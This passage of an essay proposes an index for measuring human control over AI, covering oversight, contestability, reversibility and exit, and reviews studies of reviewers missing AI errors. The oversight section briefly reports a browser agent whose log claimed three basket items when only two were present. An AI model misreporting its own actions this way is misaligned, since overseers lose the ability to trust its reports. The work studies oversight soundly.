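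Developers' decisions can also be divided into domains. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory to study how society could control AI, including at stages of development such as the choice of data and objectives. An index could rate these choices and the decision to release a model separately, because a company whose board can block a release may have left the choice of training data almost entirely to automated tools.

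The main drawback is the amount of coding required. Eight sectors in 15 countries, with three domains in each sector, make 360 units. With five coders for each unit, the project would need 1,800 sets of ratings a year, not counting those for developers. A pilot would have to start much smaller, perhaps with the areas Moon and Boudreaux single out as high-stakes: democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Military decisions are among the most important of these and probably the hardest for outsiders to observe.

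### One benefits agency, several answers

Suppose a national benefits agency buys an AI system from a foreign company to assess disability claims. Caseworkers have time to read each recommendation, and they often override it. The agency's managers can switch the system off for a week and catch up by hand. But they can't change how it weighs medical records against work history, because the company fixed that when it built the system. The government can't replace the company either, since the only other supplier uses the same underlying model. The company's engineers can retrain or withdraw the system whenever they like.

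A coder thinking of the caseworkers would score this arrangement high, and one thinking of the government would score it low. Both know the facts, but a statistical model might count their disagreement as evidence that one of them is unreliable.

Most of the disagreement disappears once coders rate separate decisions. Whether a particular claimant gets paid is one domain, and a caseworker can settle it alone. How the system weighs the evidence is another, which the company controls. The choice of supplier is a third, and there the government has little real choice. (How easily it could leave is a question for the exit component.)

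Weighing the evidence also raises a problem of timing. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* describes residents who take their complaints to elected officials, although the system's priorities were settled earlier, during design and authorisation. If the agency signed its contract in 2023, a coder looking at 2026 might find no decision to rate. The coder should therefore rate each year whether anyone could still reopen that decision. If nobody can, control is low in 2026, even though people made the original choice freely.

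### Weighting the units

Readers will still want a figure for a country or for the world. Coppedge and colleagues describe V-Dem's country units as "modular" by design. Someone who wants a single score for the British Empire can combine the scores of its parts, perhaps weighting them by population, but could not recover those scores if V-Dem had only scored the empire as a whole. This is a good reason for an AI index to collect ratings by decision domain, even if most people read only the national figures.

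The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. If a country of 100 million people scores 0.3 for human control and two countries of 10 million each score 0.9, the average is 0.7 when each country counts equally and 0.4 when each person does. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, prefers to count people when the aim is to reflect the experience of individuals, a point he makes about V-Dem's global figures in *The problem of assessing democratic decline*. An equal average is still useful to someone who wants to know how many governments are managing the problem well.

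Weighting by population works less well for combining decision domains within a country. A system that recommends music and one that balances the electricity grid might both affect 50 million people, but losing control of the grid would be far worse. Weights could instead reflect how much harm could follow if people lost control of the decision. People will judge this differently, so the designers should set the weights before they see any scores, to prevent anyone from choosing weights that flatter a particular country. They should also leave out how hard the harm would be to undo, because the index already measures reversibility and would otherwise count it twice.

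Whatever weights are used, a good average can hide a dangerous exception. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes domains. This minimum has to hold in each domain, because strong human control over school timetables doesn't make up for weak control over a missile command. A national report should therefore give the lowest score among the high-stakes domains alongside the average.

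### Power across borders

Basu has a more serious objection to national scores, and weighting by population does not resolve it. He imagines a world of democracies in which one major power begins to undermine the rights of people in other countries while keeping its own democratic institutions. Every country's score would stay the same, although democracy in the world would have declined. He argues that the leaders of a major power can matter as much to people in a small, dependent country as their own government does.

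National scores can leave some people out. In V-Dem, Coppedge and colleagues generally exclude territory occupied in wartime from the scores of both the occupier and the occupied country. Crimea, for instance, has not been counted in Russia's score or Ukraine's since 2014.

AI creates a similar gap without any occupation. Suppose hospitals in 40 countries rely on a system from a foreign developer, whose government orders it to cut off one of those countries. That country's hospitals lose the system overnight, although its laws, regulators and staff have not changed. A national score that covered only domestic oversight would have been too high for years.

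For each decision domain, coders could record which foreign companies or governments can settle the decision or halt the system. Suppose a country has ten high-stakes domains. Its own officials can override the AI system in all ten, but one foreign supplier could halt the systems in six. The country would have good domestic control and 60% external dependence. Researchers could also add up these records by supplier to find out how many domains around the world one company could disrupt, which national averages can't show, however they are weighted.

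External dependence should be kept separate from the core score, as should inequality between people. When a foreign executive can halt a hospital's software, a person still has that control. A country can also reduce its dependence by building its own system, but then supervise it badly.

Basu offers no formula for the cross-border part of his measure and expects designing one to be complex. For AI, much of the difficulty would be in tracing who depends on whom. A benefits agency may not know which developer it relies on, because the firm it pays could be renting its model from another company.

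## Four components: oversight, contestability, reversibility and exit

"How much control do people have?" is too broad a question for a coder rating one decision domain, such as the award of disability benefit in one country in 2026. Designers could split human control into four components. Oversight capacity is the ability of the people in charge of an AI system to notice and correct its errors. Contestability is the ability of people affected by a decision to learn of it, appeal it and win. Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and completely an organisation can undo a decision or withdraw a system. Exit is the ability of people and institutions to refuse AI or replace it without undue hardship.

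Under the rule proposed earlier, oversight, reversibility and exit belong to the narrow core of the index, and contestability gets a separate score.

AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make*, a research plan for measuring disempowerment, uses a different division with three parts: whether people can follow how decisions are made, whether they can decide without AI, and whether their decisions still affect outcomes. Deciding without AI is close to reversibility and exit, while the effect on outcomes fits better in the companion score proposed earlier. The plan has no separate part for appeals, which matter a great deal to someone who has lost a benefit.

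### Oversight capacity

An overseer needs information about what the system is doing, time to consider it, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to correct it. If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless.

Overseers often get their information from the system itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers watched people use an AI agent that operates a web browser. One participant wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

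Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve, while users who rarely need to step in lose track of what the system is doing and eventually lose the skill to take over. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to intervene. There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. Evolution AI, a document-processing software company, quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on doctors whose tumour detection rates had dropped by about six percentage points after several months of working with AI assistance during colonoscopies.

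Organisations can give human overseers different roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people who approve each decision, people who watch for exceptions, and people who set objectives and review overall results. Those who approve each decision tend to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, and those who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time. Those who see only overall results learn late that an individual has been harmed.

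Sometimes authority exists only on paper. The same work mentions a manager who is officially responsible for a system but neither understands it nor can change it. A coder who relied on the organisation chart would see a human in charge and score oversight far too high.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. If a benefits system sends caseworkers only the claims it marks as uncertain, they won't see the claims it got wrong with high confidence.

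### How often people catch AI's mistakes

Many organisations depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss a lot.

Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors in 2025. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately, so the catch rate was about a quarter to a third. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives the same range and adds that the doctors caught omissions about as often as outright errors.

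Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

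*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had a much larger sample of 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked carbon emission figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures but told the workers that AI had produced them. Workers corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. These results are discouraging because simple software could find many of the copying errors, so organisations need people mainly for the errors that take judgment.

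Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of labelling a grade as AI-generated in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to an AI system or a colleague. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the fair grade was 8, and the suggestion therefore too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the suggestion was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 points if it was attributed to AI. The regression estimate of the label's effect is larger, at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the fair grade was 2, and the suggestion too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

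A better display may not help people catch an agent's errors. In a controlled experiment, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They each used an ordinary display and a redesigned one that listed the agent's assumptions and linked its claims to evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. The published averages imply that participants spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one.

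AI can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. With the assistant, people made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the requirements and worked 24% to 34% faster. But they were using AI to check other people's paperwork, which is easier to trust than using AI to check AI. AI assistance also doesn't always help. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social science, and the teams without AI found an average of 0.7 more major errors than the teams with an AI assistant.

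Warnings are a cheaper remedy. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into the agent's work, rotating reviewers before they tire, and maintaining reviewers' skills in the underlying job. These proposals are sensible, but their position paper doesn't test them.

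Averaging these results into a single human catch rate would be a mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial tasks. AI suggestions in the experiments were also wrong unusually often, from about a fifth of the time to more than half. Errors are probably rarer at work, which may make reviewers less careful, but they may also be more careful because their mistakes have consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

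An index would therefore need evidence from each decision domain. The most direct indicator is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch during their ordinary work. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, already treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing like any other. The test would have to be repeated as models change, because the advantage reviewers get from knowing things the models don't shrinks as models improve. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* reanalysed earlier work in which people seemed to oversee AI models successfully, and found that they had probably benefited from this advantage.

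Another indicator is the number of cases each reviewer must handle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Coders could also ask whether any reviewer overruled or stopped the system in the past year, and what happened to that person afterwards.

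The time spent on each review, which Boudreaux suggests tracking, is a weaker indicator than it seems. In *Bias in the Loop*, total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. Reviewers need a minimum amount of time, but a reviewer with two minutes per case may do no better than one with a single minute.

### Contestability

People can appeal a decision only if they learn that it went against them and have some idea why it might be wrong. They must then find the time to appeal and reach a reviewer willing to overturn the result. This is easier when notices are clear, refusals are explained, appeals are free, deadlines are long and reviewers are independent.

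Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Half of them learn enough to suspect a mistake, a fifth of those appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed. If nobody else appealed, the agency could truthfully report an overturn rate of 60%, although it corrected only 60 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals.

Overturn rates are worth collecting, but they are ambiguous on their own. A high rate may mean that reviewers are independent, that the original decisions are poor, or that only people with very strong cases appeal. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers defer to it. An agency could resolve much of this ambiguity by having new reviewers assess a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. The reviewers shouldn't see the AI system's recommendation, because such recommendations swayed the radiologists and teachers in the experiments.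 The agency could then estimate the share of wrong refusals that appeals correct, which is a much better indicator than the overturn rate. Other useful indicators are the share of people who receive a usable explanation with the decision and the typical wait for an appeal result.

Default judgments show how a formal right can mislead. A defendant in a debt case has the right to dispute the claim, but a court that grants a default judgment has heard only from the creditor. A coder who checked only the rules would still find a full right of defence. Similarly, if nobody uses an agency's appeals procedure, claimants may be satisfied with its decisions or may not know that they can appeal.

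Appeals also miss some errors. A student with an unfairly low grade may complain, but one with an undeserved high grade almost certainly won't, so overseers have to find the lenient mistakes themselves. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers were more inclined to leave harsh grades alone when they came from AI, so appeals matter most for the errors that reviewers were less likely to fix.

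Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions, people can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. The word "solely" gives agencies an incentive to have a caseworker approve every recommendation, since they may then be able to argue that the article no longer applies.

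The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to interpret a system's outputs and to override or reverse them. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the start of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A coder rating 2026 should therefore not treat Article 14 as already in force, and the right to an explanation may have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

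Even when all these rights apply, they depend on people's ability to review AI decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that both Article 22 and Article 14 rely on a human as the safeguard. If that person defers to the system as often as the reviewers in the experiments did, a claimant can exercise every right in the law and still lose a case she should have won.

### Reversibility

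Reversibility depends on how quickly, at what cost and how completely an action can be undone, and an organisation may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may restore a deleted file from a backup within a minute, but if an AI agent has also emailed the file to a customer, the backup can't undo that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring the effects and costs that remain after a system has been restored, because restoring the system doesn't undo consequences outside it.

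Backups, saved earlier versions and delays before an action takes effect all make reversal easier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, recommends that agents offer checkpoints and a way to undo both code changes and other actions. Developers could then correct unwanted effects without having to catch every problem before approving an action. This would help with mistakes that someone notices soon, but not with a case like that of a family that lost its home after an agency wrongly stopped its benefits two years earlier.

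Withdrawing a whole system is harder, because the organisation must do the work some other way. Consider a licensing office that receives 1,200 applications a day. Before it had AI, 60 officers each decided 20 applications a day. Now 15 officers review an AI system's recommendations, and together they can process 1,500 a day. The director has clear authority to switch the system off, and the supplier has promised not to interfere.

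If she does so, the 15 officers can decide at most 300 applications a day by hand, and the backlog grows by 900 a day. Suppose serious harm begins once 9,000 people are waiting, because some can't work without a licence. The office reaches that point after ten working days. When the system comes back, it has spare capacity for only 300 applications a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 30 working days. To do without the system permanently, the office would need to recruit and train 45 more officers.

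The director can therefore stop the system, but only for about two weeks, and even this assumes that the remaining officers can still decide an application from scratch. If the problem takes three months to fix, she may reasonably decide that a faulty service is less harmful than no service and leave the system running, even though she has full authority to stop it.

A good indicator is the longest period for which the organisation has run its essential services without the system. Coders could also estimate how long it would take to withdraw the system permanently, including the time to recruit and train staff. They could also look at individual decisions that the organisation later found to be wrong, and count how many it fully put right, including any losses that followed.

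Reversibility is also particularly relevant to the worst outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people no longer have any realistic means of restoring their influence. It notes that delegation alone need not lead to this, because people may keep real decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An office that has lost some control can still regain it if it can train new officers in a year, but the loss is much closer to permanent if nobody is left who could train them.

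### Exit

Exit means different things for a person and an institution. If a claimant doesn't want AI to assess her, she needs a human alternative. A hospital that is unhappy with its software needs another supplier, or must have been free to refuse such software in the first place.

Exit is easier when institutions can take their records with them, their contracts allow them to leave, and several independent suppliers compete. It is harder when rival products run on the same model, as in the benefits agency case described earlier. Competition can also make it expensive to refuse AI, since a law firm that does without it may lose clients to rivals that charge half the price.

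For individuals, a good indicator of exit is the extra time and money that the human route takes. For institutions, coders could count the suppliers that don't share a model and estimate the cost of moving to one of them. They could also record how many institutions have switched or refused in recent years. A low count is hard to interpret, because institutions that stay may be content or trapped.

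Suppose an applicant declines an automated assessment and the agency assigns her a caseworker, who reads the AI system's recommendation before deciding. Given how strongly wrong suggestions influenced experienced radiologists, this is a weak human alternative. Coders should check whether the caseworker decides before seeing the system's output, or without seeing it at all.

How much burden is tolerable also depends on who bears it. An automated assessment might take two days and a human one four months. Someone who needs the benefit to pay rent could not wait that long, even if someone with savings could. Designers should give all coders the same reference case, perhaps an applicant with no savings. Otherwise, the ratings will partly reflect which applicant each coder imagined.

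### Is exit just reversibility from the user's side?

Reversibility and exit overlap somewhat. When a hospital drops an AI system and goes back to scheduling operations by hand, it both reverses an earlier decision and leaves a supplier. A separate component for exit would add nothing if every case were like this.

People can have exit without reversibility. A patient may be able to have a doctor read her next scan without AI, but nothing can undo the unnecessary operation that followed the AI's reading of her last one. A system can also be reversible without offering exit. A benefits agency may be able to restore its old procedure within a week, while its applicants have no way to refuse automated assessment.

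The two components are therefore distinct, but they can share causes. Trained staff, for example, make it easier for an agency both to withdraw a system and to offer applicants a human alternative. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) list oversight separately from human autonomy in a training framework for engineers and ethics reviewers, but acknowledge that one safeguard can serve several requirements. This overlap works well in a training session, where the aim is to get people to discuss a case, but in an index it could lead to counting the same staff twice.

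A simple rule would remove most of the double counting between reversibility and exit. Reversibility would cover returning to the situation before a decision or to a service without the system, and exit would cover switching to a human alternative or another supplier, or never using the system at all. Trained staff would then count towards reversibility if they could run the whole service, and towards exit only if applicants could ask for them. If coders in a pilot still gave the two components nearly identical scores in every domain, the designers should merge them.

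### Goal-setting as a fifth component

None of the four components measures whether people set the goals an AI system serves, although this is part of the working definition of human control. The benefits agency could have attentive caseworkers, fair appeals, an old procedure it could restore and a second, independent supplier, and a foreign company's engineers might still decide how much medical records should count relative to work history.

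*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "tracking" for whether a system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. Coders could turn this into an indicator by asking whether the people responsible for a system changed one of its objectives in the past year, and whether its behaviour then changed accordingly. The second question matters because a minister can announce new priorities that are never implemented in the software.

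Goal-setting is related to contestability but differs from it, because an appeal concerns one decision while a goal affects every decision. If 500 claimants win appeals against the same weighting of medical records and the agency never changes that weighting, contestability may be fairly good but goal-setting is poor.

The main argument against adding goal-setting as a fifth component is that coders may not have enough evidence to score it. A system's effective goals can come from its training data, its supplier's choices and the agency's instructions, and outsiders may see only the instructions. Goal-setting is still worth including in a pilot, scored separately from the core. If coders can't agree even on who last changed a system's objectives, the designers should drop the component until better evidence is available.

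### When the components move apart

Better oversight can lead to deeper dependence. At an earlier stage, the licensing office still has 45 officers. Over two years it improves its monitoring, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch rises from 40% to 70%. The managers now trust the arrangement, so they don't replace officers who leave, and the number falls to 15. With 45 officers, the office could have switched the system off for 30 working days before 9,000 people were waiting. With 15, it could do so for only ten days, so reversibility has fallen by two-thirds even though oversight has improved.

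Trust can grow even when oversight hasn't improved, as with the redesigned display that made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. A manager who relied on the reviewers' confidence might cut staff for no good reason. One kind of oversight may also weaken another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes the hypothesis that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed look less closely at its requests for approval. If so, introducing live monitoring could make a company's approval checks less careful.

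Exit and oversight can also conflict. A hospital that changes its AI supplier every year is clearly able to leave any of them, but its staff must learn a new system each time and may never know one well enough to recognise its typical mistakes. Another hospital might use the same system for ten years and know its faults thoroughly, but no longer be able to manage without it.

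## Writing questions that coders can answer

Two experts could agree on all the facts about a hospital's use of AI and still give opposite answers about how "reversible" it is. One may consider whether the hospital can turn the AI off, and the other whether the harm from failed operations can be undone. Dividing human control into components narrows the subject, but coders also need questions about things they can find out.

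### What V-Dem's election-violence question does well

Coppedge and colleagues try to write questions whose meaning is clear and stays the same across countries and decades. If V-Dem asked "Was the election peaceful?", coders would have to decide for themselves what counts as peaceful. Its actual question covers the campaign, polling day and the aftermath. It leaves out violence by the government, so coders don't have to weigh a police crackdown against a brawl between party supporters.

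Each answer has a loose label and a description of what happened. "Almost" peaceful means a few isolated violent acts in which nobody died and very few people were hurt. "Not really" means significant violence in limited parts of the country, in which a few people may have died. A coder who is unsure which label fits can compare the descriptions with news reports.

Some cases are still hard to score because the descriptions combine how long the violence lasted, how far it spread and how much harm it did. Suppose a bomb kills 40 people in one town on one afternoon. The death toll suggests a score of 0, the worst answer, but the length and spread of the violence suggest a 2. An AI index could reduce this problem by including a rule for which consideration takes priority.

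Designers won't foresee all such cases, so they need a pilot. V-Dem's 2011 pilot yielded roughly 3,700 ratings per expert. The team then revised the questions and consulted scholars outside the project before settling the wording.

A pilot of the AI index would produce far fewer ratings, but it could still copy V-Dem's choice of an easy and a hard case from each region. For example, it could pair a benefits agency that publishes its appeal results with a military unit that publishes almost nothing. If coders can answer a question only for the agency, the designers should rewrite or drop it.

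Coders in the pilot should also name the fact that decided each answer. If they cite the same fact but choose different answers, the question's wording is probably unclear. If they cite different facts, they may need better evidence. Short invented cases would help separate the two problems, because every coder would have the same facts.

The pilot should also include coders who work in languages other than English. In recent rounds, 19% of V-Dem's experts answered in French, Spanish or Russian. "Human control" is awkward to translate because the French *contrôle* often means checking. "Could the staff switch the system off?" is less likely to change meaning in translation.

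### Two AI rubrics from 2026

Two recent scoring rubrics partly overlap with the proposed index. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six dimensions. Rost had used pass or fail in an earlier paper, but added levels because real institutions often succeed only in part.

The corrigibility and non-domination dimensions are especially relevant here. Corrigibility concerns whether an outside body can correct or halt an AI system. Non-domination concerns whether people can effectively challenge decisions that affect them, so it closely resembles contestability.

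Coders rate corrigibility as strong if an outside body has the legal power to correct, change or halt the system and has demonstrably used that power. They rate it as adequate if the power has demonstrably been used but is limited in scope or enforcement. The rating is strained if correction depends mainly on voluntary compliance or on internal or indirect channels, and failing if no external mechanism exists.

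The scale for non-domination is similar. A strong rating requires clear rights to challenge decisions, accessible procedures for doing so, and evidence that people use them. The rating is strained if people can formally object but face serious barriers, such as a lack of information or money, and failing if they have no effective way to object.

| Arrangement | Corrigibility | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
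| Risk-scoring tools in US criminal sentencing | Adequate | Strained |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Strained |
| International nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Strained | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Strained | Failing |

Medical devices do best because the US regulator can recall them or require changes. Five of the six arrangements are strained or failing on non-domination, compared with three on corrigibility. Rost suggests this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, but people need some understanding of a decision before they can challenge it.

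This is plausible, but Rost offers it only as a hypothesis. One person made all the ratings. The most capable AI systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so we can't tell from six cases which of the two causes the strain.

Some of the ratings also show that two answers on the scale can both be true, which should never happen. The voluntary commitments fit two levels of corrigibility. Developers do correct their own systems, which suggests "strained", but no outside body can make them do it, which suggests "failing". Rost chose "strained" and accepts that a reviewer could reasonably choose "failing". The UK institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which also fits the description of "strained", yet Rost rated it as "failing".

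The two adequate ratings for corrigibility rest on different kinds of evidence. Several American jurisdictions have restricted, modified or withdrawn sentencing tools. The EU AI Act includes a power to withdraw systems from the market, but Rost cites no case of anyone using it and notes that most member states can't yet enforce the Act. The rubric's wording requires demonstrated use for an adequate rating, so the Act shouldn't have qualified. Rost says the assessment concerns the design of institutions and not their performance, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

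The other rubric covers only policy documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring all of a country's official AI policies together, from statutes to voluntary guidance. A score of 1 means that a search found no relevant provision, 2 means that the provisions are vague, 3 that they are partial, 4 that they are clear, and 5 that they are comprehensive and specific.

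Four of the items concern human oversight. They cover whether a country's policies require a person to take part in critical decisions, define meaningful human control, address the oversight of autonomous systems, and specify ways to override a system or switch it off. A policy scores 2 on the last item if it mentions override or shutdown mechanisms without defining them, and 5 if the mechanisms are robust, well documented and readily available in all relevant situations.

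Prabhakar and colleagues describe the policies of seven countries and the EU but have not yet fully scored any of them. They illustrate the method with an item on legal force, on which the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would score 2. They say the next step is a full trial with several evaluators. So neither rubric comes with evidence that independent experts would give the same ratings.

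### Rules on paper and control in practice

Scoring documents lets anyone check a score against the provision behind it, but Prabhakar and colleagues accept that their method can overrate a carefully drafted law that is weakly enforced and underrate an institution that works well with few published rules.

Prabhakar and colleagues also include any policy that a government has adopted by their cutoff date, even if it isn't yet in force. The EU's delayed requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems could therefore earn points for 2026.

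Even full compliance with a rule might not ensure human control. A country gets the top score on the human involvement item if it requires a person to take part in every critical decision in high-risk uses. It could get that score even if its reviewers missed most of the AI's mistakes, as the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies did.

Coppedge and colleagues prioritize practice over rules in their indices because they want to portray the "real situation on the ground". An index of human control should do the same, but it should also record the rules, which research assistants can look up. If a hospital's rules let any manager switch off the AI system but coders report that no manager would dare, the hospital has a problem that neither fact would reveal alone.

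Asking for demonstrated use, as Rost does, is a good way to check that a power is real, but it can penalise organisations that have never needed to use it. A hospital whose AI system breaks down every month will have plenty of evidence that it can manage without the system, while one with a reliable system may have none. Coders should therefore accept a realistic rehearsal as evidence.

### Drafting a question on reversibility

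A first attempt at a question for one decision domain might look like this:

*In 2026, could the organisation withdraw the AI system and undo the system's mistakes?*

- 0: No. It could not withdraw the system, and the mistakes were permanent.
- 1: Not really. Withdrawal would have caused serious disruption, and it could undo few mistakes.
- 2: Somewhat. Withdrawal would have caused moderate disruption, and it could undo some mistakes.
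- 3: Mostly. Withdrawal would have caused minor disruption, and it could undo most mistakes.
- 4: Yes. It could withdraw the system without disruption and undo all mistakes.

*How confident are you in this answer, from 1 to 100?*

This has the form of a V-Dem question, but it would work badly. Its most obvious fault is that it is double-barrelled, meaning it combines two questions. None of the five answers describes an agency that could repay everyone it had wrongly refused but could not run for a day without the system.

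Prabhakar and colleagues have a sensible rule that an item should be divided if its parts can differ in practice, but their own item on overriding and switching off systems breaks it. A policy that defines an emergency shutdown procedure but gives staff no way to overrule individual decisions would probably score 3. A policy that lets staff overrule decisions but defines no shutdown procedure would probably get the same score, which couldn't show which power was missing.

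The draft also relies on words like "serious" and "moderate", which coders will interpret differently. Worse, their meaning will probably change as AI improves. Suppose a licensing office took two weeks to decide an application in 2019 and takes an hour with AI in 2026. A return to two weeks would now feel like serious disruption, so the office's score would fall because the AI had become faster, even if the staff could still do everything they did in 2019.

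One of Prabhakar and colleagues' items also has a reference point that changes over time. A policy's score on it depends on whether current or near-future technology can meet the policy's technical requirements, so the score could rise over the years even if the policy's text stayed the same. That is reasonable for a measure of feasibility, but a measure of human control needs a more stable standard, or its scores for 2026 and 2030 won't be comparable.

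The reference period is also too loose. If the office had 45 officers in January and 15 in December, the coder would have to guess which month the question is about. The confidence rating needs more explanation. A coder who picks one of five answers at random has a 20% chance of being right, so it is unclear what a confidence of 10 would mean. V-Dem attaches descriptions to several points on its confidence scale.

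A revised version could ask only about withdrawal:

*Suppose the organisation had switched off the AI system without warning in 2026, and had only the staff, records and equipment it had at the time. How long could it have kept its service above the minimum standard?*

- 0: Less than one day.
- 1: At least one day, but less than one week.
- 2: At least one week, but less than one month.
- 3: At least one month, but less than one year.
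- 4: One year or more.

*If the answer changed during 2026, give each answer and the date of the change.*

*How likely is it that you have chosen the right answer? Enter a number from 20 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain).*

The designers would set the minimum standard for each domain before coding began. For the licensing office in the earlier example, it could be a backlog of no more than 9,000 applications, the point at which serious harm begins. With 45 officers, the office could stay within that limit for 30 working days without AI, so the answer would be 3. With 15 officers, it could do so for only ten working days, and the answer would be 2.

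A fixed standard can become too low as people come to depend on AI. If AI lets a hospital treat twice as many patients, a minimum based on the old numbers would understate the harm of losing the extra treatment. The designers could review the standards every few years. Whenever they change one, they should have coders answer under both the old and new standards for a year, so that users can see how much of any change in the scores came from the new wording.

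The index should include a separate question about correcting mistakes. It could ask coders to consider the wrong decisions that the organisation discovered between January and June 2026, and say how many of the people affected had, by 31 December, got back what they lost. This gives the organisation at least six months to put each mistake right. An organisation that hardly looks for mistakes will have few to correct and may appear to do well, so coders should read the answer together with the evidence on oversight.

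To answer the revised question on withdrawal, coders must still imagine something that may never have happened. They will often be unsure, particularly near the boundary between two answers. But they can now base their estimates on staff numbers, caseloads and past breakdowns, whereas with the first draft they had little more than an impression to report.

### Coding events and coding states

V-Dem codes its election questions as events and dates each one to the day of the election. Coders answer them only for years when the country voted. V-Dem codes its other indicators as continuing states, and coders can enter the exact date of a change. To get a yearly figure, V-Dem weights each value by the number of days it lasted. If a country scored 0.8 for the first nine months of a year and 0.4 for the last three, its figure for the year would be about 0.7.

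The revised question on withdrawal is about a state, namely an organisation's ability to manage without AI on any given day. A companion question could be about an event: what is the longest time in the past three years that the organisation ran this service without the AI system? The answer would be easier to verify, because a breakdown or a rehearsal usually leaves records.

Elections are good events to code partly because governments usually have to hold them, even when they expect to do badly. Organisations mostly choose when to switch off their AI systems, and those that expect to cope without them may be the most willing to try. An index based on these shutdowns could give a flattering picture of the organisations that rehearse them and no information about the rest.

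The core score should therefore come from questions about states of affairs, with events as supporting evidence. The evidence would be much better if regulators required every organisation in a high-stakes domain to run without its AI system for a set period each year, ideally starting on a date it didn't choose.

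## Coding from incomplete and nonpublic evidence

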